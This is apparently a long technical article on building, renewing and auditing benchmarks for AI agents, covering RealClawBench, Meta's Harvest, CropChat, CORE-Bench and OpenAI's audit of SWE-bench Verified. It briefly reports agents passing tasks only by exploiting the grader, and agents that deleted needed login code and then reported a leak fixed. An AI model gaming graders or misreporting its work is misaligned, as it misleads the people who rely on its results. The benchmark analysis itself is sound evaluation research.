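Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting question that at least one of five models had got wrong in at least one of four tries, so the 86% doesn't estimate how models do on everyday questions in general. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and it matters more to an agent that inspects photographs than to one that reads only text. It is unclear how far the result applies to agents. An agent's task can require dozens of simple steps, any of which could go wrong, but an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it.

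The shop's two trials per regression task would miss most failures of this kind. If the agent passes a task 95% of the time, two trials have only a 10% chance of showing a failure, while twenty have a 64% chance. Two trials a night are enough to catch a broken tool. Before a major release, it makes sense to run the whole tier twenty times, which takes 800 trials.

Even easy questions need replacing. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its launch. The company is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

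### Renewing the hard tier automatically

Writing new hard tasks by hand is slow. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) automates it for question benchmarks. A language model first describes the skill that a question tests, then writes five new versions. A model with a separate prompt checks that each answer is right and the skill is unchanged. The system gives the versions that pass to three models chosen at random from a pool of six, and keeps the versions they do worst on as examples for the next round. After three rounds, the hardest version replaces the original. Using several models makes it less likely that a question is hard only because of one model's quirks.

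On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%. The models were small even for 2025, and none was an agent. The new questions were harder but separated the models slightly less well, with scores deviating from their mean by an average of 12.2 points, down from 15.2. Three human experts checked 100 of the new questions and judged 96 correct. One faulty question asked for a comparison of speed and distance without giving the time needed to solve it.

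Even four bad questions in a hundred can be a problem, because selecting the tasks that models fail concentrates the faulty ones. Suppose 5% of candidate tasks are faulty and no agent can pass them. If the agent passes 90% of the sound tasks, about a third of the tasks it fails are faulty. If it passes 98%, nearly three quarters are. A hard tier made from an agent's failures therefore contains a larger share of faulty tasks when the agent is better.

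Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, used this kind of selection. Its makers automatically rejected every question that the models of the time could answer (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*, 2026), and experts then reviewed the rest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) later examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Those 99 questions were chosen because they required several steps of reasoning, so the error rate in the rest of the exam may differ.

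Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found the same problem in agent tasks. They audited 639 tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, including candidates that its reviewers had rejected. No agent had legitimately solved 125 of them, and only 78 of those 125 passed basic checks. Of the other 47, 14 had a reference solution that failed. In eight, at least half of the failures came from the infrastructure, and in one of these, all 18 attempts ended before the agent could do any real work. Agents could pass another four only by exploiting the grader. The remaining 21 had no clear evidence that anyone could solve them, which doesn't prove that they were broken. Even for the 78 that passed, the evidence was often limited, because 53 had only one recorded run of the reference solution.

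Before keeping a task that every agent fails, a company should therefore run the task's reference solution several times, confirm that an empty submission fails, and read the failed trials to see how far the agents got. These checks take little time compared with tuning an agent for weeks against an impossible task.

They would still miss tasks that fail because of the harness. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, rose from 42% to 95%, mostly because of a change of harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the Princeton team that maintains the leaderboard, reports that switching to Claude Code raised the score to 78%. The rest of the rise came from correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing a ninth, whose dataset was no longer online. A hard tier made from the first run's failures would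 have contained 26 of the 45 tasks, but the same model failed only two after these changes.

The better harness did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the original harness and 42% in Claude Code. Trying a second harness is still a useful check on a task that seems impossible.

The Princeton team noticed many of the grading errors only because the agent had become good enough to expose them. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few found the correct but unexpected solutions that the grader rejected. So the graders in a hard tier need another review after each big improvement in the agents, even if they worked well before.

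The team had a private set of tasks based on different papers, which it had planned to use for its next round of tests once an agent passed 80%. It prepared this set alongside the original benchmark, so it didn't choose the papers because current models failed on them. A company can do the same by setting aside a random sample of customer requests, including ones its agent handled well, and starting to use them when the current hard tier gets too easy.

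## RealClawBench: turning user sessions into tasks that match real demand

A random sample of customer requests needs work before it can serve as a test suite, because the requests refer to files and records that the tester may not have, they contain private details, and nobody has written down what a correct result would be. In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with these problems for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read and edit files and run commands. They turned logs of real use into 281 tasks, each with its own files and grading program, and tried to keep the mix of tasks close to the mix of requests.

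### From 450,766 calls to 281 tasks

OpenClaw's logs record each call to a language model, and one conversation can produce many calls. The researchers merged the calls into sessions and then narrowed these down:

| Stage | Number left | What the researchers took out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a model | 450,766 | |
| Sessions | 110,170 | Sessions containing only automatic text |
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | Chats in which the agent had no tools |
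| Cleaned sessions | 40,713 | Scheduled jobs, templates, messages between agents |
| High-quality sessions | 6,995 | Unclear requests, greetings, secrets, duplicates |
| Gradable sessions | 5,260 | Sessions with no final state that a program could check |
| Draft tasks | 414 | Sessions that did not become drafts |
| Final tasks | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or unreproducible tasks |

About one in 270 of the sessions with tools became a task. One task is to create an animated lesson on the chain rule in calculus. The user's conversation remains private, but the published task shows what each step produced.

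The researchers rebuilt the *workspace*, the folder of files that the agent starts with. Here it holds four files, including a storyboard that describes the scenes. When a session relied on a private service, they substituted stored data if possible and otherwise rejected the session.

RealClawBench also rewrote the request so that it made sense without the surrounding conversation. The new version specifies the storyboard file, where to save the script, the animation library (Manim), the number of scenes (seven), the picture size and the background colour. A rewrite must keep the request in its original category and not hint at the solution.

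The grader is a program with fixed rules, so it always gives the same result for the same files. It checks that the script exists, compiles, imports Manim, defines at least six of the seven scenes, sets the right picture size and background, and contains Chinese text and a formula. It also requires a final block of code that executes when someone runs the file directly.

Before release, the researchers ran agents on the draft tasks to find bugs such as missing files or leaked answers, and reviewed the tasks by hand. They publish the rewritten requests, the cleaned workspaces and the graders, but not the logs.

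Fixed rules can miss errors. For example, the chain-rule grader never renders the animation, so a script that compiles and then crashes can pass. The grader also checks for a final block of code that Manim scripts don't normally need and that the instruction printed in the paper doesn't ask for. An agent could fail for leaving it out, contrary to Anthropic's rule that a task description must mention everything the grader checks.

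On the 281 tasks, a language-model judge that was given only the agent's final reply agreed with human verdicts 32% of the time, compared with 82% for a judge that was also given evidence from the run, such as tool summaries and the grader's checks.

### Choosing the mix before filtering

Lv and colleagues drew their candidates from the 40,713 cleaned sessions before filtering for quality, because filters remove more of some categories than others. Suppose 60% of a shop's requests concern damaged goods, 30% late parcels and 10% disputed charges, and a quality filter keeps 50%, 20% and 10% of these, respectively. A sample of the remaining requests would contain 81% damaged goods and only 3% disputed charges. If the shop sets targets of 60, 30 and 10 tasks before filtering, the filter will still be uneven, but the shop will notice the shortage and can look for more disputes.

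Common categories receive tasks in proportion to their share of sessions. Rare ones receive a guaranteed minimum, though the paper doesn't state its size. Without a minimum, a category that makes up 0.1% of sessions would be missing from a random sample of 281 about three times out of four. The final set has 31 subcategories. The largest, analysing how code behaves, has 27 tasks, while document conversion and project setup have two each. Two tasks are too few to give a useful pass rate, though they can show that an agent fails completely at a kind of work.

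To check whether the final set still resembled its source, the researchers calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero for an exact match. It was 0.029 bits for task type, 0.023 for the number of user messages, 0.045 for available tools and 0.023 for the number of tool calls.

These values are small but not negligible. For comparison, a 50–50 split and a 70–30 split diverge by 0.030 bits, while a random sample of 281 sessions across five task types would diverge from its source by only about 0.003 bits on average. The guaranteed minimum for rare categories probably explains part of the excess over random sampling, and uneven filtering may explain the rest.

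Three of the four measures also describe the original sessions better than they describe the tasks. Every task gives the agent one standalone instruction and the same set of tools, whatever the user's session contained. The number of tool calls then depends on the agent. A close match on the number of user messages therefore doesn't mean the benchmark tests long conversations.

### Weighting the score by demand

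Because rare categories get extra tasks, a plain average gives them too much weight. Lv and colleagues define a score that corrects for this:

S_t = Σ_c p_t(c) × r(c),

where p_t(c) is the share of users' requests in category c during period t, and r(c) is the agent's pass rate on that category's tasks. They report no values for it, but the refund agent shows how it works. Suppose the shop starts selling subscriptions in the spring:

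| Request | Agent's pass rate | Share in March | Share in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Late parcels | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Unwanted renewals | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The score for March is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 40, or 82%. The score for September is 63%, which is 19 points lower, even though the agent is exactly as good at each kind of request as before.

The shop should use the September figure to estimate how many customers get a correct result. To find out whether the agent has changed, it should keep March's shares fixed, which gives 82% both times. If an update has meanwhile raised the pass rate on renewals to 50%, the September score becomes 68%, 14 points lower than in March. Changes in demand lowered the score by 19 points and the update raised it by 5, so a manager who saw only the total might withdraw a good update.

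The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two months is 0.149 bits. This measures how much demand has changed, but not whether requests have become harder, because the measure is symmetric. It would be the same if the months were swapped and the score had risen by 19 points.

A weighted score can also become less precise as demand changes. If the suite has only four tasks about renewals, the standard error of that pass rate is about 24 points. This adds 2.4 points of uncertainty to the total in March, when renewals make up a tenth of requests, and 12 points in September, when they make up half. The shop needs more renewal tasks before it can trust the new score.

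### Results, and a second set from later logs

Lv and colleagues ran 14 models, all from May 2026 or earlier, three times on each task in the same OpenClaw harness, with a limit of ten minutes per trial. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average success rate, at 65.8%, and GPT-OSS 120B the lowest, at 42.7%. Cost did not predict performance well. A full run cost $46.54 with Opus 4.7, $61.87 with GPT-5.5, which scored slightly lower, and $11.87 with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which came third.

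Lv and colleagues then applied the same procedure to a later period, in which 11,638 sessions with tools yielded 3,505 cleaned sessions, 512 gradable ones and 34 final tasks. They emphasise that the gradable share of cleaned sessions held up, at 14.6% compared with 12.9% before. But cleaning removed a much larger share of sessions than before, so the gradable share of all sessions with tools fell from 6.9% to 4.4%. The second set needed about 340 sessions per task, so replacing all 281 tasks at that rate would take about 96,000 new sessions.

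Users' requests changed a little between the two periods. Among the cleaned sessions, the divergence was 0.010 to 0.022 bits on the four measures. For task types it was 0.0135 bits, while chance would produce about 0.0002 if sessions are independent, so the change is probably real. The paper gives no dates for the two periods, so readers can't tell how fast demand was changing.

GPT-5.5 came first on the second set with 71.6%, but the set has only 34 tasks, so the standard error is about 7.6 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 86%. On the original 281 tasks, the margin for a leading model is about ±5 points. More trials on the same tasks would hardly narrow either margin. The second set can show that the procedure still works, but not whether the newer requests are harder, unless the difference is very large. The researchers call it a sanity check, not a replacement for the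 main leaderboard.

### Success in all three trials

The paper reports how many tasks each model solved at least once in three trials, but not how many it solved all three times. The published figures do limit what that number can be. If a model solved K tasks at least once and had S successes in total, it solved between S − 2K and (S − K) / 2 tasks all three times. The lower limit applies if it solved the rest of the K tasks twice each, and the upper limit if it solved them once each. For Claude Opus 4.7, this means it solved between 47% and 61% of the tasks in the main set all three times.

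Of the 34 newer tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 25 at least once in three trials. It had 73 successes out of a possible 75 on those tasks, so it must have solved 23 or 24 of them all three times. MiMo V2.5 Pro solved 26 tasks at least once, the most of any model, but had only 60 successes, so it solved between 8 and 17 tasks all three times. The paper's only repeated-trial measure counts tasks solved at least once, so it ranks MiMo above GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 was far more consistent.

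In the paper's example of a code repair, very different failures receive the same score of zero. The agent has to stop a program from including a raw error message, which might contain a user's access tokens, in an exception. Across repeated runs of several models, 18 trials passed and 26 failed. Some of the failed agents fixed the leak but didn't print a confirmation that the task asked for. Others deleted login functions the program needed and then reported that the leak was fixed.

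Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, do report all three measures. They built CropChat, which has 242 programming tasks, from public records of developers working with agents. The best of the 12 combinations of model and harness, Kimi-K3 in Codex, passed 39.3% of trials. It solved 57.3% of tasks at least once in three trials and 23.8% in all three. Across all the combinations, results were mixed on 22.8% of tasks.

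### How realistic the tasks are

Lv and colleagues compared RealClawBench with other benchmarks by sorting each one's tasks into categories of OpenClaw use and measuring how far the mix of categories diverged from that of the original logs. RealClawBench was closest, at 0.146 bits. *WildClawBench*, a set of 60 original tasks that agents perform in OpenClaw, was next at 0.283. SWE-bench was at 0.615, Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 0.905 and OSWorld at 1, which means it had no category in common with the logs. RealClawBench was also closest to the later logs, at 0.120 bits, although none of its 281 tasks came from them.

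The 0.146 bits is five times the divergence reported for task types in the same set, so it must be based on different categories, probably finer ones. By this measure, 27% of the tasks would have to change category for the mix to match exactly.

The comparison also measures closeness only to OpenClaw's users. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools and three public collections of sessions. In sessions with at least three messages, each source had a visibly different mix of requests, and users moved between types of request in different orders. They conclude that no benchmark is realistic for everyone and that benchmark makers should say whose work their benchmark represents. A company that copied RealClawBench's mix of tasks would be matching OpenClaw's users rather than its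 own customers.

A benchmark can match the categories of user requests perfectly and still have the wrong difficulty. Suppose half the questions users ask about their code are simple lookups, which an agent passes 90% of the time, and half are open-ended, which it passes 40% of the time. Its pass rate on these questions overall is 65%. If a program can check answers only for the lookups, the benchmark will include only lookups and the agent will score 90%, though the category's share and the divergence stay the same.

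Several of RealClawBench's filters could have this effect. The researchers dropped requests that needed a subjective or aesthetic judgement. They also dropped failed sessions that left no checkable result, which probably included some of the hardest requests. The filters were also more likely to remove tasks that needed logins, private services or a graphical interface, and so to exclude problems such as expired passwords. Lv and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. A company testing its own agent could keep more of these tasks by giving the agent test copies of internal services.

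Benchmarks drawn from developers' sessions can differ widely in difficulty. GPT-5.5 passes about 25% of trials on CropChat and about 65% on RealClawBench. Lu and colleagues kept only work that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, and a solution has to pass a set of tests and a quality review. Knowing only that a benchmark comes from real sessions therefore gives little indication of how an agent will perform for a particular company.

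Rewriting also changes a task's difficulty. It often adds constraints such as a path or format. By a count of phrases, 92% of RealClawBench's rewritten instructions state such a constraint, far more than in most of the other benchmarks, but the users' original requests may state fewer. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 718 opening requests from real coding sessions stated little beyond the problem itself, compared with 7% of the tasks in two SWE-bench benchmarks. When they cut 381 benchmark tasks down to this style, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points.

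The original short messages would not necessarily be a fairer test, because real users add details as they go and an agent working alone can't ask for them. In CropChat and a companion set from a company's private records, 87.6% of tasks depend on something the developer said after the opening message. Lu and colleagues had a model write task descriptions for 34 pieces of work that spanned several sessions. Descriptions written from only the first message covered 26% of the requirements, while those written from every session covered 75%.

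A task that gives the agent everything at once is more convenient to run than the real work. Slinko and colleagues tested the effect of splitting 700 programming tasks into successive messages. Success rates didn't change consistently across four models, but the cost roughly doubled. A benchmark of standalone requests may therefore estimate the success rate fairly well but badly underestimate the cost.

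### Privacy and consent

Usage logs can contain passwords, customers' records and unpublished work. Lv and colleagues remove sessions with secrets, strip private identifiers from the rest and exclude anything they can't safely reconstruct. A description of someone's work may still identify them after their name is removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) shows that models with web search could match anonymised interviews with scientists to the scientists' publications. *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies the same risk in all 1,250 interviews in that collection, most of them with people in other kinds of work.

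Benchmark tasks can also reveal whose sessions they came from, since a rebuilt workspace can preserve a project's folder structure and function names. Rare requests are the easiest to trace to one person, and guaranteeing a minimum for rare categories increases their share of the release. Privacy reviewers should therefore check whether someone could recognise the project, as well as search for names and passwords.

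Lv and colleagues write that the procedure should use only data collected under appropriate consent, retention and access rules. Consent is harder to apply to a benchmark than to an internal log. A developer who agrees to share a session can't consent for the customers whose emails are in the session's folder. And if the developer later withdraws consent, the publisher can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

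One answer is to use sessions that people have chosen to make public. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) continually collect coding sessions from public repositories, and they had almost 18,000 when they described the dataset. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), the developers had opted in to sharing their logs. CropChat draws on this collection. But open-source developers who share their logs may not ask for the same things as a company's customers.

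Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains used private sessions only for anonymous statistics, such as how often users ask for an explanation. They adapted public programming tasks to match those statistics more closely, so no user's session appears in the benchmark. This protects users better than rewriting their requests, but the benchmark reproduces only the features the researchers measured. A company can also build tasks from its own logs and keep the tasks private, as Cursor does with its coding benchmark. This avoids the risks of publication, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the graders.

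## Meta's Harvest: a benchmark rebuilt as the code base changes

Private tasks can stop working when the software around them changes. This happens quickly at Meta, where engineers constantly edit one very large shared code base. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic procedure that turns developers' requests to an AI coding assistant into test tasks. The first benchmark it produced is Harvest, which has 132 tasks. Meta has to rebuild Harvest regularly because old tasks expire.

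### Why old tasks expire

A tester can test an agent on an old bug in a small open-source project by downloading the code and installing the tools from the time of the bug. *BenchMeUp* (2026) recommends saving both in a container, which packages code with the software it needs to run.

Meta's old code depends on services and tools that a tester can't restore. The services for searching code and finding files index the latest version and keep little history. Compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days. Build systems often use precomputed indices of the whole code base, which expire within days or weeks, and current tools may not be able to rebuild them for old code. Company policy may also forbid running outdated code near live services.

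Jha and colleagues therefore build each task on the current code. They take a finished change, reverse it while leaving everything else up to date, and ask an agent to do the work again. The reversal fails if later edits conflict with it. These conflicts accumulate, so a benchmark that never added tasks would steadily shrink. If it lost 5% of its tasks each month, for example, only 71 of 132 would still work after a year.

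In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tried simple reversal on 621 bug fixes from public benchmarks and got a working task from only 81 (13%). When they also matched old code to its new form, or had an AI agent recreate the bug, they got 500. Across 900 rebuilt tasks of several kinds, four coding agents solved 41.1% of both the originals and the rebuilt versions. An agent solved one version but not the other 10.3% of the time. Two identical runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified differed about as often, so much of this disagreement may be chance. Rebuilding could therefore keep many older tasks in use, but it takes more work and creates more chances to introduce errors.

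Containers don't fully prevent expiry either, because a task may still download packages or read a web page. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months of its release and found that 28 needed repair, 12 of them because something outside the task had changed. When they reran 19 agents on the repaired version, scores moved by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places. Most of the movement came from fixing graders that had rejected valid work, rather than from fixing expired tasks.

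The simplest check for expired tasks is to rerun each reference solution. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check because the cheaper language models they tried as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had expired. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes storing copies of the packages that some tasks download, to keep those tasks from expiring.

### From a request to a task

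Meta's assistant logs when a developer accepts its code and whether that code remains in the final, approved change. Jha and colleagues kept only changes that came from a single conversation in which the developer sent one request, so the request alone is more likely to explain the change.

One developer wrote that "the power search filter is not working properly" and pointed the assistant to a file with the right behaviour. Suppose the assistant fixed the filter by editing two files, and a colleague approved the change. The request would then go through these steps:

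| Step | What happens to the search-filter request | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Check for leaks | It doesn't mention the change that fixed it, so it stays | Requests that give the number of the fix, which an agent could look up |
| Check for templates | A person wrote it, so it stays | Automatic messages, such as instructions to summarise a conversation |
| Check that it is testable | A language model labels it a bug fix | Requests that tests can't judge, such as explaining code |
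| Reverse the change | The two files return to their broken state | Changes that conflict with newer code |
| Retrieve tests | The build system suggests eight tests | Disabled tests, tests known to be unstable, and tests that didn't pass when last run on current code |
| Check relevance | An AI agent keeps the three tests that depend on the edited code | Tests related only by name, such as one for photo filters |
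| Run three times | One test fails on the third run because the filter is broken | Tests that pass without the fix, and many failures caused by the environment |

The agent under test receives the developer's exact words and has to produce its own fix. It passes if the selected tests pass.

The leak check has a gap because agents at Meta need internal tools that can also look up past changes, and the researchers can't block these tools without disrupting normal work. They warn that a tool for displaying local edits could show the reversal itself, which contains the answer.

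The order of the steps also matters. The researchers got 108 tasks when they ran the tests once to find those that failed without the fix and then checked relevance. Checking relevance first raised the total to 132 and added tasks in Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript. It also left fewer tests to run, which made repeated runs practical.

### Unstable tests and false inconsistency

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Jha and colleagues ignore the first two of the three runs because tests often fail while Meta's build system is still preparing the test environment. In the original procedure, some of these failures looked like evidence that a fix was missing. The tests later passed even when an agent had changed nothing, which raised the agent's score.

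Counting only the third run avoids many of these errors, but it doesn't show that a test is stable. A test that fails at random 20% of the time has a 20% chance of failing on that run. The researchers drop failures whose logs match known infrastructure problems, but other random failures can get through. Requiring all three runs to fail would be stricter and wouldn't need any more runs. A sound test should fail every time the fix is missing, while the unstable test would fail all three runs only 0.8% of the time. That figure would be higher if the environment also caused failures in the first two runs, but it could not exceed 20%.

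The procedure also doesn't rerun the selected tests with the fix in place. The researchers assume these tests pass because they passed when last run on current code. If one of them fails 10% of the time on correct code, an agent that writes the same correct fix in every trial would pass three trials in a row only 73% of the time. The risk of failing a correct fix grows with the number of tests. One Harvest task has 39 tests that fail without the fix. If each independently failed 1% of the time on correct code, an agent that always writes a correct fix would pass that task 68% of the time, and three times in a row only 31% of the time.

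*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes test flakiness, in which the same test can pass or fail on the same code, from an agent that behaves differently between runs. A tester can tell them apart by saving the agent's code and rerunning the tests on it. If a result changes, the cause is the test or its environment. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found that test code often lacks the information needed to identify flakiness, so reading the test is often not enough.

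Change2Task, by Qi and colleagues, uses a stronger check. The tests must pass on healthy code, fail once the researchers have recreated the problem, and pass again after the repair. The researchers then repeat the runs and remove unstable cases.

### How accurate the automatic filters are

Meta can't have people check every task each time it rebuilds the benchmark, so Harvest's quality depends on its automatic filters. Two of the researchers tested both language-model filters by judging samples themselves and settling disagreements by discussion.

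To check the testability filter, Jha and colleagues judged 50 requests it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. They agreed with 47 of the acceptances but only 40 of the rejections. For example, the filter had misclassified "Can you add some logs" as a request to investigate a problem rather than change code. They report that the filter finds 82% of testable requests, but that figure depends on the sample's even split between accepted and rejected requests. If the filter rejects 80% of all requests, with the same error rates among acceptances and rejections as in the sample, it finds only 54% of testable ones. Harvest therefore loses many usable tasks but admits few untestable ones.

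They judged the relevance of 25 accepted and 25 rejected tests and disagreed with three of the acceptances and four of the rejections. Three wrong acceptances in 25 could mean a true error rate from about 4% to 30%. An irrelevant test does little harm unless it also fails on the third run.

The researchers describe the filters as about as accurate as people because the testability filter matched the final human verdicts 87% of the time and the relevance filter 86%, while the two annotators initially agreed with each other 85% and 70% of the time, respectively. These figures aren't directly comparable, because when two annotators disagree, one of them can still match the final verdict. If they agree on 70% of cases and one of them is right in each of the others, they match the final verdict 85% of the time on average. By this measure, the relevance filter was about as accurate as a person,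 but the testability filter was somewhat less accurate than the annotators, who would average 92.5%.

### Results on 132 tasks

According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, 47.7% of Harvest's tasks are in Hack, a programming language developed at Meta, and 18.9% are in Python. SWE-bench uses only Python. The median change in Harvest is 39 lines and the mean is 698, mostly because of one change of 77,879 lines. The median task has only one test that fails without the fix, so a narrow patch could pass it without doing everything the developer wanted.

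Jha and colleagues ran five models three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of tasks on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 42.9%. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership gives 57.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above Haiku and below the other three. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so the results are more useful for understanding the benchmark than for assessing current agents.

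With three trials per task and an intraclass correlation of 0.7, the margin of error for a leading model is about ±7.5 points when the tasks are treated as a sample of similar work at Meta. The one-point lead of Opus 4.6 could therefore be chance, as the researchers recognise, but its 15-point lead over Haiku is too large for that. If two agents run the same 132 tasks, the benchmark could reliably detect a difference of about five points or more. Harvest can help Meta choose between models of clearly different ability, but it could easily miss a three-point drop after an update.

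The researchers also charted whether each model solved each task in all three trials, in some or in none. Many tasks had the same result every time, and fewer had mixed results. A company could use such a chart to find the tasks with mixed results, then rerun the tests on the saved code before blaming the agent.

### Changing the harness

In a separate comparison, Jha and colleagues gave agents either a basic harness or an advanced one with about three times as many tools, including better code navigation. Agents solved more tasks with the advanced harness. With Opus 4.6, searches made up 31% of tool calls in the basic harness and 13% in the advanced one.

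The researchers also tested context files, which are developers' notes on a project's conventions and build system. The files raised the basic harness's solve rate by 6.4 points but made its runs about 32% slower. They didn't help the advanced harness and may have made it slightly worse. The researchers think the advanced harness's tools already gave the agent the information in the notes.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. With an intraclass correlation of 0.7, one run per configuration would give the 6.4-point difference a standard error of about 3.3 points, leaving it just short of significance at the 5% level. Three runs would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points and make the gain fairly convincing. Old additions to a harness are worth retesting after its tools improve, because they may no longer help.

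A harness may also score higher just because it is faster. On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the Terminus-2 harness. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as much time. Time limits matter in real use too, but a company that can let its agent work overnight might choose a different harness than a company whose developers are waiting for an answer.

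### The work the deployed agent could not do

Every Harvest task comes from a request for which a developer accepted AI-written code and a colleague approved the result. The benchmark therefore leaves out requests the assistant couldn't handle, so it may fail to measure the improvements developers want most.

Suppose developers make 100 requests. The agent has a 90% chance of completing each of 50 easy ones, 50% for each of 30 moderate ones and 5% for each of 20 hard ones. It completes 61 on average, made up of 45 easy, 15 moderate and 1 hard. If those 61 become the benchmark, the same agent will pass about 79% of trials on it, even though it completes only 61% of all requests. In general, the expected score on tasks selected this way is

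p̄ + Var(p) / p̄,

where p̄ is the agent's average success rate over all requests and Var(p) is the variance of its success rates between requests.

Suppose a new agent completes 40% of the hard requests and matches the old agent on the rest. The success rate over all requests rises from 61% to 68%, but the benchmark score rises by only half a point, because 60 of the benchmark's 61 tasks are easy or moderate.

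In practice, the selection effect might be weaker. No model solved more than 58.2% of Harvest's tasks, although developers had accepted AI-written code for all of them. The original attempt may have succeeded partly by luck, or the developer may have corrected the code before submitting it. The assistant could also have used unsaved work on the developer's computer, which the benchmark doesn't restore. Harvest can therefore still measure improvement, but mainly on the kinds of work the assistant could already do.

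The benchmark also uses only single-request conversations, which leaves out long debugging sessions. Changes to documentation or the appearance of a page are hard to include because they rarely have suitable tests. Tasks that delete unused code are hard to include too, since few tests fail when the code is still there.

Change2Task starts from merged changes, whether or not an AI agent made them. Qi and colleagues used it to build 1,000 tasks from 11 private industrial code bases. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any tested on Harvest, succeeded in only 11% of trials. Selection probably accounts for only part of the difference, because 727 of the task descriptions were just tidied-up titles of the original changes and may have left out important details.

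Meta could reduce the bias by looking for requests that an engineer completed by hand after the assistant failed. The engineer's change would provide a solution to reverse and perhaps tests to run. Matching the change to the original request would be harder, because the log of accepted AI code wouldn't connect the two.

### Comparing agents when the tasks keep changing

Rebuilding the benchmark keeps its tasks working and helps keep them out of models' training data, but it makes scores from different dates hard to compare. The selection effect makes comparison even harder, because a better agent completes harder requests, which then become tasks in the next version.

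In the example above, the new agent completes 68 requests on average, including 8 hard ones. If these become the next benchmark, the expected scores are:

| Agent | All requests | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| New agent | 68% | 79% | 75% |

The old agent scores 79% on the benchmark built from its own work, and the new agent scores 75% on the benchmark built from its own, although the new agent is better. Rerunning the old agent on the second benchmark, as the shop did with Model B, shows a gain of four points. The true gain is seven points, but hard requests remain underrepresented in the benchmark.

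Rerunning the old agent also reduces noise, as any paired comparison does. With 132 tasks and three trials each, the same agent's scores on two separate benchmarks could differ by about 11 points by chance.

However, a company may be unable to run the old agent later. The provider may have withdrawn the model, and at Meta, the tools in the old harness can expire just as the tasks do. Even if the old agent still runs, its search service will cover different code. The comparison is most reliable, then, if Meta runs both agents as soon as it has built the new benchmark.

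Jha and colleagues suggest controlling for changes in the tasks by using those that survive from one version to the next, which allows a direct comparison. But these tasks may not stay representative, because they survive when nobody has made conflicting edits to the code they concern. After several rebuilds, they would come mainly from parts of the code base that rarely change, while many developers' requests might concern the parts that change most.

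## SWE-bench Verified and CursorBench: a fixed benchmark and a renewed one

A benchmark can become outdated even if all its tasks still run. SWE-bench Verified has had the same 500 tasks since OpenAI published it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because higher scores no longer meant better programming. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, builds CursorBench from its own engineers' work and renews it every few months. This keeps the tasks close to current work, but an agent that scored 63% on one version scored 28% on a later one.

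### How SWE-bench Verified aged

Each SWE-bench task consists of a GitHub issue and the project's code from before the fix. An agent solves a task if its change makes the tests for that issue pass without breaking tests that already passed. To create the Verified set, OpenAI had 1,699 problems from the original benchmark each reviewed by three software engineers, and kept 500.

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

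In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In 26 more, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. The description of one task covers a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests cover three, because the original developers fixed all three in one change. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

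The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model struggled with, and choosing tasks this way yields a higher share of faulty ones, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. If the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed. An agent that failed every flawed task could then score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

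But models passed some tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

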